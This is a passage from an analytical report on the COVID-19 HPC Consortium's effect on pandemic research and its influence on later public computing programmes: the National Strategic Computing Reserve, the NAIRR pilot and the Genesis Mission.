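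More projects planned to put their research to use than had done so. Nextgov reported in July 2020 that 27 projects had plans to move into experiments, clinics or policy. Brase and colleagues described ten projects as notable in a 2022 paper. Of these, the California forecasts had reached a health department, Duke had applied to the FDA, and Jeremy Smith's project had identified two compounds that were in trials. The others were still producing scientific findings or laboratory results.

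The organisers described the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as "mixed". They believed that the projects had contributed significantly to scientific understanding, but that those closest to patients had done less well because of the problems with data access, medical contacts and computing experience already described. Their explanation is plausible, but the six-month target also did not suit much of the work they supported. Drug design was one of the largest categories of approved work, and a newly designed molecule almost certainly could not help within six months, although a forecast or an existing drug might.

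Two independent reviews support the view that computers helped to find active compounds, but neither measures a benefit to patients. The Pharma 4.0 review describes both the Moonshot's work and the Argonne group's later screening paper as quick and effective, based on the strength of the Moonshot's inhibitor and on how closely the screening paper's network reproduced docking scores. *Recent Advances in SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* calls the activity of the Argonne molecule moderate.

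### What the consortium changed

A project's success is not proof that the consortium made a difference, because the same team might have found a computer elsewhere. The Smiths had done so in February 2020. The NSF, the Department of Energy and several companies were also offering computing time for COVID-19 research before the consortium opened.

The papers' acknowledgements don't show what each of these sources contributed. Clyde, Brettin and colleagues thank the consortium, a Department of Energy supercomputing project and the department's National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory, which had pandemic relief money from Congress. An earlier paper from the same effort, *Targeting SARS-CoV-2 with AI- and HPC-enabled Lead Generation* (2020), individually credits Argonne's computing centre and machines in Texas and San Diego. Those centres all belonged to the consortium, but they could also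 give researchers computing time directly.

Researchers' own accounts are helpful but hard to interpret. David Loftus and Viktor Stolc, who studied the genetics of severe COVID-19, told Nextgov that they probably could not have done their full analysis without the consortium's resources. But both worked for NASA and were using one of its supercomputers. Established users such as Thomas Cheatham, who already had large NSF allocations, probably gained time and scale rather than the ability to do the work at all.

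Some teams might also have managed with less computing. *Using Bayesian Optimization to Accelerate Virtual Screening for the Discovery of Therapeutics* proposed a method that uses each batch of docking results to choose which molecules to try next, meant to let smaller clusters find promising drugs without docking every molecule. More docking would not have removed the later obstacles of obtaining and testing compounds. Clyde, Galanie and colleagues wrote that computational results alone would be no solution without a quick way to do both.

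Estimating the consortium's causal effect on research would require a comparison group, such as teams whose proposals narrowly missed approval. Researchers could track whether those teams found other machines, how long they waited and what they produced. Outsiders cannot do this without the consortium's records of declined proposals.

The consortium probably made the most difference to teams that were ineligible for the usual programs, such as overseas groups that could not have led a request to XSEDE. Some European groups could have used PRACE's fast track instead, but researchers in countries without a comparable scheme had fewer alternatives.

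## How later plans for public computing used the precedent

Before the consortium was a year old, federal officials were already planning a permanent emergency computing reserve openly based on it. Its influence on AI programmes is harder to trace. One NSF grant pays a team to apply the consortium's methods to AI research, but elsewhere the only link is that the same people or companies are involved, which does not show that anyone copied the design.

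### The emergency reserve

In December 2020, OSTP asked for public comments on a National Strategic Computing Reserve. A few months later, the consortium's leaders argued for it in the Scientific American article *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*. They compared the reserve to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stockpile, and acknowledged that their ideas were "still embryonic".

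In its October 2021 blueprint, the National Science and Technology Council compared the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the Merchant Marine, civilian aircraft and ships that can assist the military in a crisis. This comparison fits better than one to an oil reserve, because a government can store oil until it needs it but cannot store unused computing time. The reserve's computers would have to do ordinary work between emergencies, as the airlines' planes do.

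Under the blueprint, a permanent programme office would sign agreements with the computers' owners in advance, work out which emergencies should activate the reserve and hold at least one exercise a year. In a crisis, it would review proposals, match them to machines and record how much computing each project used. A separate federal body would approve the rules for activating the reserve and sharing out its resources. Applicants would have to show that they were ready to start and explain how they would release their data and code.

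Much of the council's plan addresses the consortium's operational faults, such as having no permanent staff or shared usage records. The council also wanted agreements that could cover proprietary data and provide for reimbursing owners.

The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and a software platform to connect the machines another $2 million. Based on agencies' experience with similar arrangements, the council also estimated that a reserve needs 20% more computing capacity in normal times, which would cost an agency 20% of its yearly investment in computing resources. For an agency that invests $100 million a year, that would be $20 million, five times the cost of the office and platform combined.

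Under one option in the blueprint, the government would fund this extra capacity at federally supported centres, which could use it for their normal work most of the time. In return, the centres would commit a much larger share of their machines and support staff during an emergency. The consortium had no such claim on anyone's computers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a consortium member, also told the council in its comments that providers should not be able to opt out when their resources matched an identified need.

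Progress since then has been slow. In a July 2022 presentation to federal computing officials, *National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)*, Parashar (2022) called the consortium a "great success" and asked how to "move beyond ad hoc approaches". His next steps included exercises based on disaster scenarios. The government later set up a pilot office for the reserve. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research across agencies, reports in *Ann Schwartz* that the government appointed Schwartz as the office's first programme manager to plan its structure, policies and processes.

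*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes an exercise held on 21 August 2024. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, brought together 20 experts, mostly from government agencies. They discussed how the reserve might respond to a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and to an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State. For the eruption, they considered what would be needed after one week and after six months.

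The participants had not settled what the reserve was for. They thought it should respond to some regional disasters as well as events on the scale of COVID-19, but not to all of the dozen or more emergencies that the Federal Emergency Management Agency might be handling at once. They also left open whether its main job in a disaster should be to support research, such as predicting an eruption's effects on the atmosphere, or to help with immediate operations, such as planning evacuation routes. An evacuation model might have to run within minutes, so this choice would affect which machines, staff and agreements the reserve needed.

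Legal authority was a major obstacle. Cohen and Patel report that agencies could solve technical problems fairly quickly, but that getting permission to take part or share resources could take months and might require action by Congress or the president, even in a crisis. In 2020 the organisers arranged access to federal machines within days, but the main government participants then were the Department of Energy, the NSF and NASA. The reserve is meant to include more agencies. A reserve that handled sensitive data or emergency operations would probably also need permissions that the consortium's open research did not.

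The exercise could not show whether companies would accept binding commitments, because none took part. The sponsor had chosen to consult government first, and Cohen and Patel recommended bringing in companies, academics and emergency managers next.

Towns, Rosenfield, Sexton and Hoang, who had all helped run the consortium, attended a workshop in March 2025 on using computers to support decisions in emergencies. The *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025), from an organising committee that included Parashar, found "a clear need to create and establish" the reserve, nearly four years after the blueprint. This finding is not an outside endorsement, because people who had helped run the consortium took part in the workshop. The report also recommended exercises twice a year and a body to coordinate the work.

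In February 2026, NITRD still described the pilot office as an initiative "to envision a pathway" to emergency computing, and the most recent activity it listed was the March 2025 workshop. The office, which is the consortium's most direct successor, therefore has a detailed design but no record of running research projects in an emergency.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers and educators computing, data and models for AI. A federal task force set out a plan for it in January 2023. The task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). The NSF started a pilot in January 2024.

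Like the consortium, the pilot pools computing from public and private owners. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) lists 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, which contribute resources in kind. For example, NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would give one million hours on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, enough to run about 114 of these chips for a year.

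The table compares how the two schemes work. Details of the pilot come from the NSF and the NAIRR Pilot's description of its own management.

| Step | COVID-19 consortium | NAIRR pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on COVID-19 | AI research and education in any field |
| Eligible users | Researchers in the US and abroad | US researchers and educators |
| Application | One online form | One online portal |
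| Review | Volunteer specialists, including members' staff | Procedures run by a federally funded allocations group |
| Matching | A committee of the machines' owners | Pilot staff working with providers |
| Onboarding | Host sites, helped by the matching committee | Providers, helped by a funded user-support group |
| Usage records | Separate records at each site | Reporting coordinated by the allocations group |
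| Top-level governance | Companies, universities and agencies | Federal agencies that contribute resources |

The pilot's funded working groups and coordinated usage reporting address two of the consortium's main weaknesses. The pilot also limits companies' formal power more than the consortium did. IBM's Gil chaired the consortium's board, whereas only federal agencies sit on the pilot's steering committee. Companies can give their views through a separate partner forum.

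Both schemes could have inherited their single portal and shared review from the same earlier NSF programmes, so the resemblance does not prove that the pilot's designers copied the consortium. The NAIRR Pilot says that its management structure follows the task force's recommendations, and NSF says that it built the pilot on its existing investments in supercomputers and user support. The consortium had also borrowed from the NSF, through XSEDE. In Scientific American, its leaders credited the NSF with nearly four decades of experience running decentralised computing partnerships.

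The clearest direct link is NSF award 2501232, worth $896,755 and running from 2025 to 2027. According to its abstract, reproduced in Pandemic PACT's *Advantaging the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, the project will use the consortium's "policies, procedures, and tools" to support the pilot and eventually the full programme. It aims to allocate AI resources more efficiently, improve proposal review and reporting, build partnerships and develop governance for a varied group of providers. Pandemic PACT, which tracks research grants, lists no publications from the project so far.

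John Towns, who helped run the consortium's review and matching, leads the project with Christine Kirkpatrick. This gives the pilot first-hand knowledge of what worked and what went wrong in 2020. But the award started at least a year after the pilot, so it is evidence of an attempt to improve the pilot, not of where its original design came from. The abstract describes the consortium as a "successful model", but it outlines the team's plans and does not test that judgement.

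### From pilot to permanent programme

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's AI research infrastructure. In September 2025 the NSF invited bids to run an operations centre. A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

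The centre will run the national portal, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and gradually take over suitable functions from the pilot. NSF's terms bar the centre from using the award to buy or operate the computers on which researchers run their projects, or to hold competitions to select and fund such resources. The $35 million is therefore not comparable with the $2.6 billion that the task force requested for the whole programme. Even with permanent staff, the programme will still depend on agencies and companies for its computing capacity.

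NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects, with more than 25 private partners. Bruch gives a broader count of about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states over two and a half years. NSF had reported just over 400 after the first 18 months, so the pilot added more users in the next year than in its first 18 months. The consortium supported 114 projects over about two years. That total is not directly comparable with the pilot's count of users, which includes educators, and neither measures how much computing each project received.

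Neither the NSF nor the San Diego centre mentions the consortium in its announcement of the operations centre, but the consortium and the operations centre have many people and institutions in common. Both supercomputing centres belonged to the consortium, and Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, sat on its board. Parashar co-leads the National Data Platform, a $24.5 million project described in *National Data Platform Receives NSF Category I Award* (Bruch, 2026). The operations centre will coordinate with NSF programmes, including the one that funds the platform. Few American institutions run computing on this scale, so some of the same people and institutions would probably have been involved even if the consortium had never existed.

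### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, by executive order in November 2025. Two of the consortium's founders have held senior positions connected with it. In December 2025, insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) identified Gil as the department's Under Secretary for Science and the mission's director. Kratsios was then director of OSTP, and the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) still listed him in that post in May 2026.

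IBM, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, AMD and NVIDIA all contributed to the COVID-19 consortium and are also among the organisations listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*.

In February 2026 the Department of Energy created the Genesis Mission Consortium, a public-private partnership. By July its members had committed more than $800 million in computing and cloud credits, access to AI models, expertise and direct funding, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The total does not separate computing from other support. The consortium also has purposes besides giving outside researchers a single place to apply for computer time. In a March 2026 presentation, the Department of Energy (2026) said that its tasks included extending the department's outreach and finding partners who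 could respond jointly to funding opportunities.

No public document appears to credit the COVID-19 consortium with inspiring Genesis. insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* (2025) instead traces the programme to the Integrated Research Infrastructure strategy, a plan for a national network of scientific supercomputers that the department first proposed in 2020. Gil and Kratsios may well have drawn on their experience of the consortium, but their involvement alone does not establish that.

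In a 2026 letter, OpenAI revived the comparison with oil. It urged the US government to secure "strategic compute" in advance and cited the Strategic Petroleum Reserve as an instructive precedent. OpenAI was concerned with the government's own ability to use advanced AI, whereas the consortium and NAIRR were set up to serve outside researchers.

### Whether the model transfers to AI

In his 2022 presentation, Parashar made the practical case for the consortium as a model, crediting it with bringing government, universities and companies together, quickly creating a common portal, and developing ways to review projects, match them to machines and get researchers started. None of this was specific to a virus. AI researchers also benefit from applying once instead of approaching each machine's owner separately, and companies can contribute spare capacity without setting up their own review panels.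 Towns and Kirkpatrick's project likewise aims to use the consortium's methods in the pilot and then in the full NAIRR.

The argument about quick agreements is weaker. The National Science and Technology Council praised the consortium for meeting urgent needs without formal partnership agreements, but without them the consortium could not take proprietary work. A permanent programme has time to negotiate terms on private data, reporting and how long a contribution will last, so it has less reason to accept the same restrictions.

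The main published doubt is about the donors' motivation. Participants in the 2024 exercise told Cohen and Patel that the consortium had relied on volunteers in an extraordinary situation, and that a standing reserve might get a different level of engagement. The council attributed the consortium's rapid creation largely to existing investments and a shared sense of urgency. These comments were about an emergency reserve, but the concern applies even more to AI research, which has no comparable emergency to keep donors involved.

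So far there is little sign of donors leaving the NAIRR pilot. The NSF counted 28 private partners in September 2025 and "over 25" a year later, but a partner could cut its contribution sharply and still be counted. Genesis could also draw on the same donors, since NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI support both programmes. These companies also have commercial reasons to contribute, such as introducing researchers to their products. That could sustain their support for longer than goodwill alone would, but it might influence which resources they offer.

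The evidence suggests two further objections that these documents don't make. The first is that demand for AI computing is continuous. Most requests to the consortium came early, and Cohen and Patel report that the consortium wound down naturally as requests dwindled. Owners could therefore delay other work and expect to get their machines back. The NAIRR pilot's growing number of users suggests that an AI programme can't count on a similar decline. If such a programme took time from existing scientific computers, the delays to other research could become permanent. It would need dedicated capacity, and the blueprint's 20% is no guide to how much, because that figure assumes only occasional emergencies.

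In its 2022 presentation to the NSF's governing board, the Department of Energy listed the consortium under partnerships that address a national emergency, alongside the responses to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. It put scientific user facilities, which serve outside researchers year after year, in a separate category, building national capabilities. A lasting supply of AI computing has more in common with those facilities than with the consortium.

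The other inferred objection is that providers may compete with the researchers they are supposed to help. OpenAI and Microsoft are both partners in the pilot and sell AI products, while one of NAIRR's goals is to advance AI "interpretability, security, and trust". A researcher might want to use donated computing to expose a fault in a donor's model or build a free alternative. There is no evidence here that a company has blocked such a project, but a donor that controls access to its machines could do so, or a researcher might avoid a sensitive question to keep a good relationship.

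Federal control of the pilot's steering committee offers some protection, and the pilot could send sensitive projects to government machines if those machines had capacity. A stronger safeguard would adapt Hewlett Packard Enterprise's proposal for the emergency reserve to bar companies from withdrawing computing from an approved project because the research examined or competed with their products.
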